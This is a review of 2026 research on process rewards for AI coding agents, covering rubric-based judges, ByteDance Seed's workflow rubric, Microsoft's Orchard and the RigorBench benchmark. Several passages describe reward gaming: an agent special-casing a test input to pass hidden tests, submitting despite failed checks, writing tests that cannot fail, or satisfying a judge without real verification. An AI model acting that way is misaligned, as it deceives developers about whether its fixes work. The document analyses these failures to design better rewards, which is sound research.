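# Rewarding AI agents for following disputed professional practices: test-driven development, bug reproduction and code review

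## Process rewards, rubrics and disputed practices: the background

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a software project's files, run commands and see their output. Developers train such agents on real programming problems and reward the attempts that end in working code. Several research groups publishing in 2026 also reward how the agent worked. Many of the habits they reward are customs of human programmers, such as writing a test before the code, reproducing a bug before fixing it, or keeping a change small enough for a colleague to check. Programmers adopted these customs long before language models could write software, and still disagree about how much some of them help.

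### How an agent learns from hidden tests

A small bug shows how the training works. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function, `kernS`, that turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that the function crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. According to the error message, the program had tried to read the variable `kern` before giving it a value.

Programmers call such a report an issue. The agent receives the issue's text and a copy of the project as it was before the repair. It looks for the faulty lines, edits them, perhaps runs something to check the result, and submits its edits as a patch. A trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and what the tools returned.

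Tests that the agent has never seen then run on the patched code. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Others already pass on the old code and should still pass after the repair, so they catch damage to the rest of the project. For `kernS`, the human repair came with one new test line, which checks that the text that caused the crash now gives the right expression. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A reward like this, which depends only on the final result, is called an outcome reward.

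Developers usually apply it in two stages. They first use rejection sampling, which means collecting several attempts at each issue, discarding those that fail the tests, and training the model to reproduce the rest. According to *CodeScout* (2026), the attempts often come from a stronger model, which a smaller one learns to imitate. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, commonly a group of them at the same issue. The training procedure compares the attempts within each group, then makes actions from the better ones more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely. Group sizes vary widely. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 64 attempts per issue, while Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) used groups of 8 in *Orchard*, an open-source training framework led by Microsoft Research.

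The gains can be large. Song and colleagues raised the share of issues an open model resolved on a standard benchmark from under 10% to 57.8% with imitation, and then to 61.4% with reinforcement learning.

That benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team compiled it with 93 software developers, who screened 1,699 candidate issues for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, counted 231 issues from the web framework Django and 75 from SymPy, which together make up more than 60% of the set. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard on 1 September 2026, with 97.0% of the issues resolved. The small open models in most published training experiments score well below that, which leaves room for a better training method to raise their scores.

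But the hidden tests are an imperfect measure of whether a fix is correct. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Every frontier model the company examined could recall the human fix or the exact wording of some issues, evidently from training. Engineers also audited 138 issues that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved reliably, and found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent that repairs the program correctly but picks another name fails. Developers build many training sets similarly from public issues, so some good work probably gets a reward of zero in training too.

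### Why designers add process rewards

A process reward is a training signal that depends on how the agent worked, regardless of the final result. Designers give two main reasons for adding one.

Outcome rewards carry no information when every attempt at an issue fails. In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt 2,401 training issues five times each. On 832 of them, over a third, all five attempts failed, leaving no successful attempt for rejection sampling to use. Doubling the number of attempts led to a success on only a small portion of these. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because no attempt in a group is better than the others when they all score 0 or all score 1. Such groups are not rare, since Song and colleagues ran between 3 and 12 attempts per issue and found that most issues were either solved nearly every time or failed nearly every time.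 A failed attempt may also include competent work that an outcome reward gives no credit for. Peng and colleagues point out that the agent may have found the right file, reproduced the bug and understood part of the cause before going wrong.

The other complaint is that an outcome reward gives a careful fix and a lucky one the same score. In the `kernS` example again, an agent could add a special case that recognises the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and returns the expected answer. The new test line would pass, but other inputs that trigger the same fault would still crash the program. Peng and colleagues describe a less blatant case, in which an agent sees one of its own checks fail, submits anyway and happens to pass. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also describe wasted steps in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, where agents repeat the same command or try to open files that do not exist, and then recover.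 Because the recovered attempt passes, rejection sampling keeps it, and the next model learns the wasted steps along with the fix.

These complaints need different remedies. If the problem is a lack of information, a designer can look for more without first deciding what good work looks like. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, return to selected points in an attempt, have the agent try a different action there, and compare how the two branches end. Lv and colleagues have a model diagnose the failed attempts and write general advice, let the agent try again with that advice, and remove the advice before training on the successes. Both methods still use the hidden tests to judge the results. Separating careful work from luck is harder because someone has to define careful work, and professional custom usually enters the reward through that definition.

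### How a rubric becomes a number

Process rewards usually rely on a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), each criterion has a rule in ordinary language, a structured description of its target, and a weight. One rule is that the agent should locate the fault, edit the code and verify the result, in that order. A second language model, the judge model, reads the agent's work and scores it on each criterion. A program multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the products.

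Suppose the judge uses a rubric with two criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. Two agents have repaired `kernS`, and both repairs pass every hidden test. Agent A ran the user's example first, saw the crash and fixed it, but also reformatted part of the file. Agent B made a two-line edit without running the example first.

| Criterion | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the bug before editing | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
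| Kept the change small enough to review | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Agent A's total is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and Agent B's is 0.7 × 0.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30. The outcome reward is 1 for both, so the process reward makes training favour A's way of working. If the designer swaps the two weights, A's total falls to 0.65, B's rises to 0.70, and training favours B's way of working, even though neither repair has changed. In setting the weights, the designer judges which habit matters more, and may have no evidence for that judgement.

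Developers use the resulting number in different ways. Peng and colleagues average seven scores and use the average as a reward in reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues, at ByteDance's research group Seed, have a judge score each of four criteria from 0 to 4, then use the weighted total to choose which of several candidate actions the agent carries out. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes a looser method, in which the designer gives the judge all the criteria and weights at once and asks for a single overall score. The designer then doesn't have to tune a formula for combining the scores, but has less control over how much each criterion counts.

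Wolfe lists several known biases in judge models, including a preference for longer answers, a preference for the judge's own output, and poor assessment of problems that the judge could not solve itself. Designers can check the judge against human labels or show it a trusted answer. Huang's and Peng's groups both let the judge see the reference patch, the human-written fix that comes with the issue. These measures help make the scoring accurate, but they don't establish whether the criterion is worth rewarding. Even if a judge correctly found that Agent A reproduced the bug and Agent B did not, the designer would still not know whether reproducing it did any good.

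### Three practices and one bug

Test-driven development (TDD) means working in short cycles of writing a failing test, writing the code that makes it pass, and cleaning up. To repair `kernS` this way, a programmer first writes a test that checks whether the function turns the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` into the expression 2x/(x−1). The test fails because the function crashes. The programmer then changes just enough code to make the test pass, tidies the result, and may start another cycle with a different input. In test-last development, the programmer repairs the function first and then writes the same test. Both methods can produce identical files, so a judge has to look at the order of events in the trajectory to tell them apart.

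Reproducing the bug requires less than TDD. The programmer only has to trigger the failure, with a test or a throwaway script, before changing the code. The `kernS` issue already includes a script of a few lines that triggers the crash, and running it again after the repair shows whether the crash is gone. However, a script that checks only for the crash would also pass a patch that stops the crash but returns the wrong expression. A proper reproduction test also checks the answer, so it can serve as the first test in a TDD cycle for the bug fix. A rubric that lists both practices as separate criteria may therefore reward the same work twice.

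Code review means that someone other than the author reads a change before it enters the project. Reviewers generally want the change to be small and confined to one purpose, since they have to understand all of it. A two-line repair of `kernS` with a sentence on why `kern` had no value is quick to read, but the same two lines are easy to miss in a reformatted file. A reviewer would probably also object to the special case for `(2*x)/(x-1)`, which passes the hidden test. A reward can include review as a criterion on the patch, such as whether it is small and focused, or use a judge model that acts as the reviewer.

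### What it means to dispute a practice

A person can doubt that a practice belongs in a reward without thinking the practice is foolish. There are three kinds of doubt, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The average effect of a practice is sometimes unclear because studies contradict each other or measure a difference too small to separate from chance. For example, a hundred programmers might fix bugs like the one in `kernS` test-first, another hundred might fix them test-last, and both groups might leave about the same number of faults. Rewarding an agent for working test-first would then push it towards a particular order of work with no measurable benefit. Larger and better experiments would clarify the effect, but they need funding.

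An average may also hide a practice that helps in one setting and hurts in another. Reproducing the `kernS` crash takes one command because the user supplied the exact text. Other crashes appear only on one operating system, or once in a thousand runs, and an agent could use most of its allotted steps on such a bug without reproducing it. SWE-bench Verified is also a narrow setting. OpenAI's annotators estimated that fewer than 10% of its issues would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, so a practice that helps there has been shown to work mainly on small repairs. A rubric with fixed weights still rewards the practice equally on every issue, unless the designer writes in exceptions.

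Researchers have measured the effects of some practices in people but not in agents. Writing tests first might help people because they are tempted to skip the tests once the code seems to work. Review might help because a second person knows things that the author does not. An agent may not have the same tendency to skip tests, and a reviewer built on the same model may miss the same problems as the author. A practice could also suit agents better than people. For example, an agent can write a test in seconds, so it might benefit from a practice that is too slow for a busy programmer. Even good studies of people cannot settle whether these practices help agents, so researchers have to compare agents with and without them.

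A disputed practice is a professional norm open to at least one of these doubts, and possibly all three. Rubric designers recognise that their own work is uncertain. Huang and colleagues describe rubric design as a largely manual process and list finding the criteria that improve generalisation as an open problem.

The simplest reason to reward a practice is that it is customary, and custom is some evidence of value because programmers may have kept a habit because it worked. A designer might instead reward habits that are common in successful trajectories. But easy bugs are easy both to reproduce and to fix, so reproduction and success would go together even if reproducing the bug contributed nothing. An experiment in which the same agent tackles the same issues with and without the practice would provide stronger evidence, though it would miss some benefits if it measured only results on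 hidden tests. For example, a small, well-explained patch may be worth rewarding because it helps the person who has to read it, but a designer would have to study readers to establish that.

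## A prescribed debugging workflow in a reward model: ByteDance Seed's rubric

Huang and colleagues wrote a complete debugging routine into a judge model's instructions, then trained a coding agent on attempts that the judge had steered. This agent resolved more issues than one whose training attempts only had to pass the hidden tests. However, it followed the routine only in part. It ran tests more often, but it wrote few additional bug-reproduction scripts, which the judge's instructions gave special priority. This makes it hard to say how much the routine contributed to the improvement.

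### Seven steps worth a quarter of the score

The judge scores each possible action from 0 to 4 on four criteria, each with a weight of 25%. The first criterion is alignment with an "ideal workflow" of seven steps, in this order:

1. Run the project's existing tests.
2. Find and read the files that matter to the problem.
3. Write and run a script that reproduces the bug, if feasible.
4. Edit the files to fix the bug.
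5. Run the existing tests and the reproduction script again.
6. Write and run a more comprehensive test script that covers edge cases.
7. Summarise the changes and finish.

An action scores well if it completes an essential step the agent hasn't yet taken. In one version of the rubric, Huang and colleagues also tell the judge to "strongly prioritize" running tests and creating or running a reproduction script, if the agent has done neither so far. Step 3 puts a failing check before the repair, but the broader tests come only in step 6, as in test-last development, so the routine isn't test-driven development.

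The other three criteria describe competent work in more general terms. Information gain is the value of what an action is likely to reveal, given what the agent already knows. Strategic value covers how well the agent uses earlier findings to narrow down the cause and plan its next move. Error control lowers the score for invalid commands, irrelevant actions and repeated failed attempts.

The workflow criterion can change which action the judge chooses, as in this invented case. Suppose the agent has just read the `kernS` issue and could either run the user's crashing example or make the correct edit immediately. The judge might give running the example 4 for workflow, 3 for information, 3 for strategy and 4 for error control, an average of 3.5. It might give the edit 1, 4, 4 and 4 on the same criteria, an average of 3.25, so it would choose running the example. Without the workflow criterion,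 it would choose the edit, which averages 4 on the other three criteria against 3.33 for running the example.

### How the judge steers an attempt

The judge uses the scores to pick actions while the agent is producing training examples, which makes the method rejection sampling with extra selection during generation. The scores aren't used in a reinforcement learning calculation.

In the turn-level variant, the agent samples several candidates for its next action at each step, either three or five in the experiments. The judge receives the agent's instructions, the issue, the history of the attempt, the reference patch and the rubric, and picks the candidate with the highest weighted total. The agent carries out that action, adds the output to its history and samples again, until it finishes or reaches the limit on actions. The hidden tests then run on the patch, and the trajectory enters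 the training set only if they all pass.

A turn-level judge has to score actions before they are executed. It can score running a test above opening a file, but it can't determine whether the test will expose anything. Executing every candidate action would require running several copies of the project side by side at every step, which Huang and colleagues considered too resource-intensive.

In the segment-level variant, the judge makes fewer choices, with more information for each. The agent produces several continuations of five or seven actions each and executes them all. The judge reads the actions and their outputs, compares the continuations in pairs and picks the one that wins most often. For the last segment, the hidden tests replace the judge, and the procedure takes a continuation that passes, or a random one if none does. With the 20-action limit that Huang and colleagues used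 for most of their data collection, the judge makes at most two choices with seven-action segments and three with five-action segments, compared with up to 20 for a turn-level judge.

Single actions often differ little in how much they help, so a weak judge may struggle to rank them. Differences build up over several actions and become easier to spot, but a bad habit can persist for a whole segment before the judge has another chance to reject it. The segment-level rubric has the same seven steps and still mentions running tests early, but it omits the instruction to give reproduction scripts special priority.

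### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The agent was a 36-billion-parameter model from the Seed-OSS family. ByteDance released the family's base models in August 2025 (ByteDance Seed, *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn*, 2025), so the agent was much weaker than the current leaders. Another ByteDance model, seed-1.6-thinking, served as the judge. The training issues came from three public collections, and Huang and colleagues removed the issues that the starting model solved in all five trials. They used 500 training trajectories for every method, then tested the trained agents on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 50 actions.

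The baseline, outcome filtering, is ordinary rejection sampling. The table gives each method's resolve rate and the share of test trajectories that contained each habit.

| Training data | Resolve rate | Created tests | Ran tests | Created reproduction script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.0% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.0% |
| Outcome filtering | 36.6% | 80.5% | 81.7% | 6.6% |
| Turn-level judge, 3 candidates | 39.3% | 82.1% | 86.9% | 8.4% |
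| Turn-level judge, 5 candidates | 42.6% | 79.6% | 87.8% | 9.8% |
| Judge on 7-action segments, 3 candidates | 40.2% | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.6% |
| Judge on 5-action segments, 3 candidates | 40.5% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 8.4% |

Adding the judge to outcome filtering raised the repair rate by 2.7 to 6.0 percentage points, or at most 30 more repairs on 500 issues. Huang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs, but a similar experiment gives some idea. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tested 32-billion-parameter models seven times each on the same benchmark. Runs of the same model differed by up to 4.8 points, and retraining with a different random seed changed the average by about 1.1 points.

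By that standard, the 6.0-point gain is probably real, while any of the other three could be mostly chance. All four variants beat outcome filtering, which is some reassurance, but it is their shared baseline, so an unlucky result for it would make all four look better than they are.

Huang and colleagues also tried a stronger starting model, adding 500 trajectories from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to its initial training, which brought its resolve rate to 48.0%. Outcome filtering then lowered the rate to 46.8%, while the turn-level judge with three candidates raised it to 50.6%. The judge model resolves only 43% of the issues as an agent, so they conclude that a judge can guide a stronger agent. They attribute this to the difference between recognising good work and producing it, and acknowledge that seeing the correct answer helps the judge. They treat the 1.2-point fall under outcome filtering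 as normal fluctuation. If so, the judge's 2.6-point gain over the starting model is modest evidence that the judge helped.

### Habits that barely changed

Agents reproduced bugs at most slightly more often under the workflow criterion, too little to explain the whole improvement. They did so in 6.6% of trajectories with outcome filtering and in 6.6% to 9.8% with the judge, depending on the variant. The best variant reproduced bugs in 16 more of the 500 trajectories and resolved 30 more issues, so the extra scripts would account for only about half the gain even if each had turned a failure into a success. That variant also created tests slightly less often than the baseline (79.6% against 80.5%). With seven-action segments, the agent resolved 3.6 points more issues than the baseline without writing any more reproduction scripts.

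Outcome filtering had already increased bug reproduction without any rubric, from 3.0% to 6.6% in the weaker model and from 19.0% to 23.4% in the stronger one. The judge then raised the stronger model's rate to 25.6%. Selecting for success therefore increased reproduction at least as much as the explicit instruction did.

The training data, which the judge affected directly, show the same pattern. Reproduction scripts appeared in 20.3% of the trajectories chosen by outcome filtering and in 19.3% to 21.7% of those the judge steered. This may be partly because the judge can only pick from what the agent proposes, but a rough calculation suggests that there are other reasons too. About 80% of the outcome-filtered trajectories have no script. If the agent were equally likely to propose one on every issue and the judge always accepted, having three candidates at each step would lower that share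 to about 0.8³, or 51%, and nearly half the trajectories would contain a script. In fact, 21.5% did with the turn-level judge and three candidates. Perhaps the judge often passed over the scripts, or perhaps the agent proposes them repeatedly on a few kinds of issue and almost never on the others. The 20-action limit may also have left too little room for a seven-step routine.

Huang and colleagues counted these habits by searching for keywords, so some of the figures may be misleading. An agent that pastes the user's `kernS` example into a one-off command has reproduced the bug, but a search for script names might miss it. The search might also count a reproduction as a test if its file is named like one.

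Running tests did become more common, rising from 81.7% to between 86.9% and 89.6%. The workflow includes running tests before and after the edit, so the criterion may have contributed to this increase. However, the variant that ran tests most often did not resolve the most issues. In the stronger model, the judge's version ran tests slightly less often than the baseline (95.8% against 97.0%) but resolved 3.8 points more issues. Counting the agents that ran a test also doesn't show whether they ran the right one or acted on the result.

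The agents also became more efficient. The weaker model took 35.2 actions per issue after outcome filtering and between 32.0 and 34.3 with the judge. The share of its trajectories with an avoidable error, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, fell from 32.7% to as low as 27.4%. Huang and colleagues attribute the shorter attempts mainly to the information and strategy criteria. For example, the judge ranked reading the first 400 lines of a file above reading the first 200, and one combined command above two separate ones. Neither ranking comes from the seven-step workflow.

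### What else could explain the gain

Every run with the judge used all four criteria and gave the judge the reference patch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the workflow criterion from the effects of the other criteria and the patch. The agent's own instructions also suggested a workflow already, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with and without one. It tests the addition of a judge that gave the agent a second incentive to work in a similar way.

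The reference patch is the most important rival explanation. Before scoring, the judge has to study which files the human fix changed and what kind of change it made, then use this to decide whether the agent is getting closer. For `kernS`, the patch would show from the start that the fault lies in that function and that `kern` needs a value. The judge could therefore steer the agent there before the agent had found any evidence of its own, which outcome filtering can't do.

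The patch affects the workflow score too. The turn-level criterion favours actions focused on code central to the "validated solution", and the segment-level one favours reading files related to the patch. A high workflow score may therefore mean that the agent followed the routine, or only that it looked at the right code. Peng and colleagues limit this problem by letting their judge use the patch only to assess the agent's own tests and forbidding it to grade by similarity to the human edit.

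*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) offers evidence that a hidden patch can improve training data. A model breaks the reference patch into facts a programmer would need to discover and steps that would lead to the fix. The procedure then favours short stretches of work that make progress through this list, and the agent in training never sees the patch. With the same agent framework and benchmark as Huang and colleagues used, the method beat outcome filtering by 0.8 to 2.8 points on equal amounts of data. With all the data it produced, the gain was 7.2 to 10.8 points, partly because the guidance led to successful attempts on issues where unguided ones had failed.

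Huang and colleagues held the number of trajectories constant, so the smaller range is the closer comparison. That range overlaps with their gains only at the lower end, but the models and training issues differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless. The experiment also doesn't isolate the patch from every professional habit, since the steps it looks for can include writing a reproduction script.

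Other process rewards have also produced gains without requiring bug reproduction. The rubric in *SWE-TRACE* covers the order of work, the files to change, the type of edit and a limit on steps. It raised the resolve rate by 2.7 points in a small model and 2.4 in a larger one, compared with reinforcement learning on test results alone. Slinko and colleagues prescribed no workflow. They had a judge mark harmful steps in failed attempts, then trained on the remaining steps alongside the successful attempts. This raised the resolve rate from 30.9% to 32.2%. A judge can therefore help by filtering out wasteful or mistaken actions, which Huang and colleagues' fourth criterion also does.

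The larger number of samples is a less likely explanation for the turn-level results. Picking at random from three independent candidates is equivalent to sampling one, so the extra candidates help only if the judge chooses well. The segment-level variant differs because its last choice uses the hidden tests. An attempt gets up to three chances to pass from its final starting point, which may bring harder issues into the training set regardless of how the judge scored the earlier work.

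Separating these explanations would take further runs, each with one component removed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *SWE-Trail* that such controls are practical in this kind of research. They withheld reference patches during data collection and included a version that chose at random between two routes the agent had tried.

### The case for rewarding the habits anyway

Huang and colleagues argue that habits in the rubric, such as writing a minimal reproduction script or running unit tests, can deserve a reward even if they barely affect the pass rate, because they may make the agent more efficient and help it handle unfamiliar problems. Like Peng and colleagues, they object that competent work in a failed attempt gets no reward.

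This is a reasonable argument for looking beyond the pass rate, but their experiment gives it little support. They found greater efficiency but credit it mostly to other criteria and to the judge's knowledge of the patch. They tested the agents only on SWE-bench Verified, so the results don't show whether the habits help in other programming languages or on other kinds of work. Their method also still discards every trajectory that fails the hidden tests, even when the work was careful.

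Huang and colleagues don't compare their seven steps or equal weights with any alternative, and they acknowledge that rubric design is still largely manual. They suggest using the scores in reinforcement learning next, where a failed attempt could receive partial credit for following the workflow.

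## Rewarding and scoring self-verification: Microsoft's Orchard and RigorBench

Huang and colleagues rewarded an agent for following a debugging routine. In Orchard, Peng and colleagues rewarded an agent mainly for testing its own work, using the judge's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting agent resolved 0.6 percentage points more issues than one trained on test results, or three more issues out of 500. They also report that the agent learned to check its work better, but they measured this with the same kind of judge score they had used as the reward.

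RigorBench, a benchmark published the same year, scores agents on engineering discipline. It rests on the broader claim that a disciplined process leads to better software. Its own results support this claim only weakly, and so does the best experiment on the human training programme it invokes.

### Seven criteria, six of them about checking

After each attempt ends, the judge reads the issue, the agent's reasoning and commands, shortened outputs, and the final patch. It cites evidence from particular steps, then scores seven criteria from 0 to 1. The process reward is the weighted average of these scores.

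| Criterion | Weight | Earns full marks | Earns zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | 0.15 | A minimal patch to the root cause, in files the agent has read | Sprawling or unrelated edits, or no usable patch |
| Self-test relevance | 0.18 | A test that shows the bug before the fix and rechecks it after | No reproduction, and no test of the changed behaviour |
| Coverage | 0.12 | The main case plus relevant edge cases and failures | One simple case |
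| Rigour | 0.15 | Precise checks of values, types or structures | A script that prints "passed" whatever happens |
| Discriminativeness | 0.14 | Tests that a wrong or partial patch would clearly fail | Tests that pass with any patch |
| Regression guard | 0.12 | A deliberate run of the relevant existing tests | No check for damage elsewhere |
| Verification integrity | 0.14 | Tests that really ran, and a submission only after they passed | An ignored failure, or no verification at all |

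Only one of the seven criteria, fix quality, concerns the patch itself. The other six concern the agent's own checks and carry 0.85 of the weight, so a perfect two-line repair of `kernS` scores at most 0.15 if the agent submits it unchecked. Another agent might make the same repair after writing a test for `(2*x)/(x-1)` and confirming that it fails. It then rechecks that expression, tries one more input and runs SymPy's existing tests. If the judge gives it 0.5 for coverage and discriminativeness and full marks for everything else, it scores 0.87.

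The order of work also affects the score. Self-test relevance, the most heavily weighted criterion, gives only about half marks for a reproduction written after the fix. An agent that repaired `kernS` and then wrote the same test would lose about 0.09. Writing the test first has an advantage, because the test's failure on the old code shows that it can detect the bug. But an agent could also check this after the fix by temporarily undoing the repair and rerunning the test.

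### Safeguards in the judge's instructions

Rewarding agents for testing can encourage empty compliance, such as writing a test that cannot fail. Several criteria are designed to prevent this. A script that only prints a success message scores zero for rigour, and a test command that finds no tests to run doesn't count as a reproduction. Discriminativeness covers subtler faults, such as a `kernS` script that checks only for the crash.

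The judge also receives the reference patch and the names of the official tests that the repair should make pass. It may use them only to assess relevance, coverage and discriminativeness, such as whether the agent's tests would reject a patch that the official tests reject. It must not penalise the agent for failing to run tests the agent has never seen.

However, the judge answers these questions by reading, and nobody runs the agent's tests on a wrong patch to see whether they fail. The official tests can also be faulty, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found. A judge that relies on a faulty official test may mark down an agent's sound test for checking something different.

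As another safeguard, Peng and colleagues tell the judge to penalise only the agent's response to an error, such as ignoring a failed test, misreporting it or submitting anyway. A good `kernS` reproduction crashes on its first run, so a judge that deducted marks for every error would punish the agent for reproducing the bug. Peng and colleagues want the score to depend as little as possible on whether the patch finally passes.

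### No formula for combining the rewards

Peng and colleagues describe the process reward as an addition to the outcome reward, but they give no formula for combining the two, either in their account of the process reward or in their appendices on training and grading. The omission is serious because different formulas would teach the agent different things.

In their general training procedure, if attempt *i* in a group earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is:

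*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the total reward is the outcome (1 or 0) plus *w* times the process score, then attempts in a group where all fail differ only in their process scores. The division by the standard deviation then cancels *w*. In a group of two failed attempts with process scores of 0.87 and 0.15, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether *w* is 1 or 0.01. Even with a tiny weight, the judge's scores would therefore completely determine what the agent learns from such a group.

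In groups with mixed results, the size of *w* can determine whether a passing patch earns more than a failed attempt. With *w* = 1, an unchecked patch that passes could earn 1.15, more than a failed attempt with a process score of 0.7. With *w* = 2, the failed attempt would earn 1.4 and the passing one 1.3, so training would reinforce the failed attempt over the passing one.

A designer could also give the process reward only to attempts that pass the hidden tests. That would separate careful fixes from lucky ones, but the agent would again learn nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. Peng and colleagues present the process reward as a solution to both problems, but without the formula it is unclear whether the reward could solve both.

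### A gain of three issues

The experiment used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified are averages of three test runs.

| Training | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.4% |
| Outcome reward | 69.1% |
| Outcome reward and teacher distillation | 69.3% |
| Process reward | 69.7% |

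The training run that used only the outcome reward improved the score by 7.7 points. To address the shortage of information, the system made up to 16 attempts at each issue and, where possible, selected a training group of eight in which three to five had passed. In teacher distillation, a larger model rates each piece of text the agent produces by how likely the larger model was to produce the same text. Distillation without the outcome reward reached 66.1%.

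Changing the random seed shifted Slinko and colleagues' results by about 1.1 points, which is more than the process reward's advantage over the outcome reward. The runs may also differ in more than the reward. The distillation run omitted the balanced selection of attempts, and Peng and colleagues don't say whether the process-reward run used it. If it didn't, the process reward may have made up for the missing selection, and its contribution could be larger than 0.6 points.

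Orchard achieves its best published result, 73.0%, when the agent trained with the process reward makes six attempts at each issue and a small separate model picks one. That model learned from the outcomes of earlier training runs, so the 3.3 points this selection adds are not evidence for or against rewarding self-verification.

### Did the agent learn to check its work?

Peng and colleagues consider the process-reward result more informative than the distillation result because they think the agent's repairs and self-verification improved together. During training, the resolve rate rose from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%, and the judge's average score rose to 0.76.

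But training is supposed to raise the judge's score, so the increase shows only that the agent learned to produce attempts the judge rates highly. Its tests may be better, or they may only look better to the judge. Scores for fix quality, relevance, coverage, regression guard and verification integrity are plotted separately, and all five improved. There are no separate curves for rigour and discriminativeness, which are the two criteria most useful for detecting empty tests and together carry 0.29 of the weight.

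The comparison also lacks judge scores for the agent trained on outcomes alone. Huang and colleagues found that selecting successful attempts increased bug reproduction without any rubric, so the outcome reward could have produced part of the improvement here too. A more independent check would be to run each agent's tests on the old code, the reference patch and some deliberately wrong patches, then count how often the tests correctly pass or fail.

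Another part of Orchard has a similar circularity. To find useful steps in failed attempts, Peng and colleagues have a model estimate the chance of success at each step, then train the agent on the stretches where the estimate rises. The estimates rose and then fell in 98.9% of attempts, which they take as a sign of accuracy. But they had instructed the model to lower its estimate at the critical mistake and not to let it rise throughout the attempt. In a more independent test, adding these stretches to 32,000 successful attempts raised another model's resolve rate from 59.3% to 61.2%, although it also gave that model more training data.

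Better checking might still help outside the benchmark, for example in unfamiliar projects, but the published tests of the process-reward agent cover only SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised an earlier model's score on that benchmark by 3.2 points but slightly lowered its score on a set of issues in other programming languages. That model had already had extensive imitation training. Gains on one benchmark therefore don't guarantee that the agent will do better elsewhere.

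### RigorBench: a score for engineering discipline

*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) measures how agents work but does not train them, though it suggests that such measurements could become a training signal. It compares four harnesses (the instructions and tools that surround a model), each running Gemini 3.5 Flash. One is a plain baseline. Another, Agent-Rigor, requires the agent to plan before it writes code. The other two, Agent-Skills and Superpowers, supply specialised tools and help manage context.

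The 100 tasks fall into five groups of 20: building features across several files, finding subtle bugs, recovering when the obvious fix fails, recognising impossible or ambiguous requests, and restructuring code without breaking it. Some tasks ran more than once, for a total of about 410 attempts. The overall score combines seven "pillars", each scored from 0 to 1.

| Pillar | Weight | What it measures | Baseline | Agent-Rigor |
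|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fidelity | 0.15 | A written plan in small steps, followed in order | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Verification coverage | 0.15 | Tests for new functions and requirements | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Recovery efficiency | 0.20 | Few, varied and cheap attempts to recover from errors | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Abstention quality | 0.10 | Declining impossible tasks and querying ambiguous ones | 0.56 | 0.57 |
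| Atomic transition integrity | 0.10 | A working project after each change | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Test assertion density | 0.20 | Checks per test, with full marks for five | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Exploration efficiency | 0.10 | Few files read for each file changed | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Agent-Rigor's overall score is 0.53, against 0.40 for the baseline. Planning accounts for 0.15 × (0.82 − 0.22) = 0.09 of the 0.13-point gap, or about 70%. This is expected, because a written plan earns planning marks on the benchmark and Agent-Rigor forces the agent to write one. Madiraju and Madiraju developed Agent-Rigor themselves and disclose the conflict of interest. They acknowledge that its high score is partly by construction. As a precaution, they fixed the tasks and scoring rules before running it.

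The pillars also measure some sensible norms in questionable ways. Exploration efficiency is the number of files changed divided by the total of files read and files changed, so an agent that edits one file without reading anything scores 1.0, while one that reads the file first scores 0.5. Orchard's judge, in contrast, deducts marks for editing unread files. Test assertion density rewards five checks per test even if all five would pass with a wrong patch, the fault that Orchard's discriminativeness criterion targets.

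Agent-Rigor scored below the baseline on assertion density. Madiraju and Madiraju suggest that its planning phase makes the agent outline tests before it has a solution, and that these tests end up with fewer checks. The difference is small, and their paper gives conflicting figures for this pillar and for exploration efficiency, but writing tests early could plausibly have this effect.

Abstention scoring has problems too. The 80 tasks that are neither impossible nor ambiguous all receive a neutral 0.5, which makes the harnesses' scores more alike. One supposedly impossible task asks for a sorting method that preserves the order of equal items, never takes more than on the order of *n* log *n* steps and needs only constant extra memory. Block merge sort meets all three requirements, so an agent that solved the task correctly could lose marks for not refusing.

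### Better harness or better process?

Agent-Rigor also had a higher average outcome score than the baseline, 0.83 against 0.64. But Agent-Skills had the lowest process score of the four (0.39) and the second-best outcome score (0.72), ahead of Superpowers, which scored 0.41 on process and 0.70 on outcome. The link between process and outcome therefore depends mostly on Agent-Rigor, which may help the agent in ways unrelated to the behaviour the benchmark measures.

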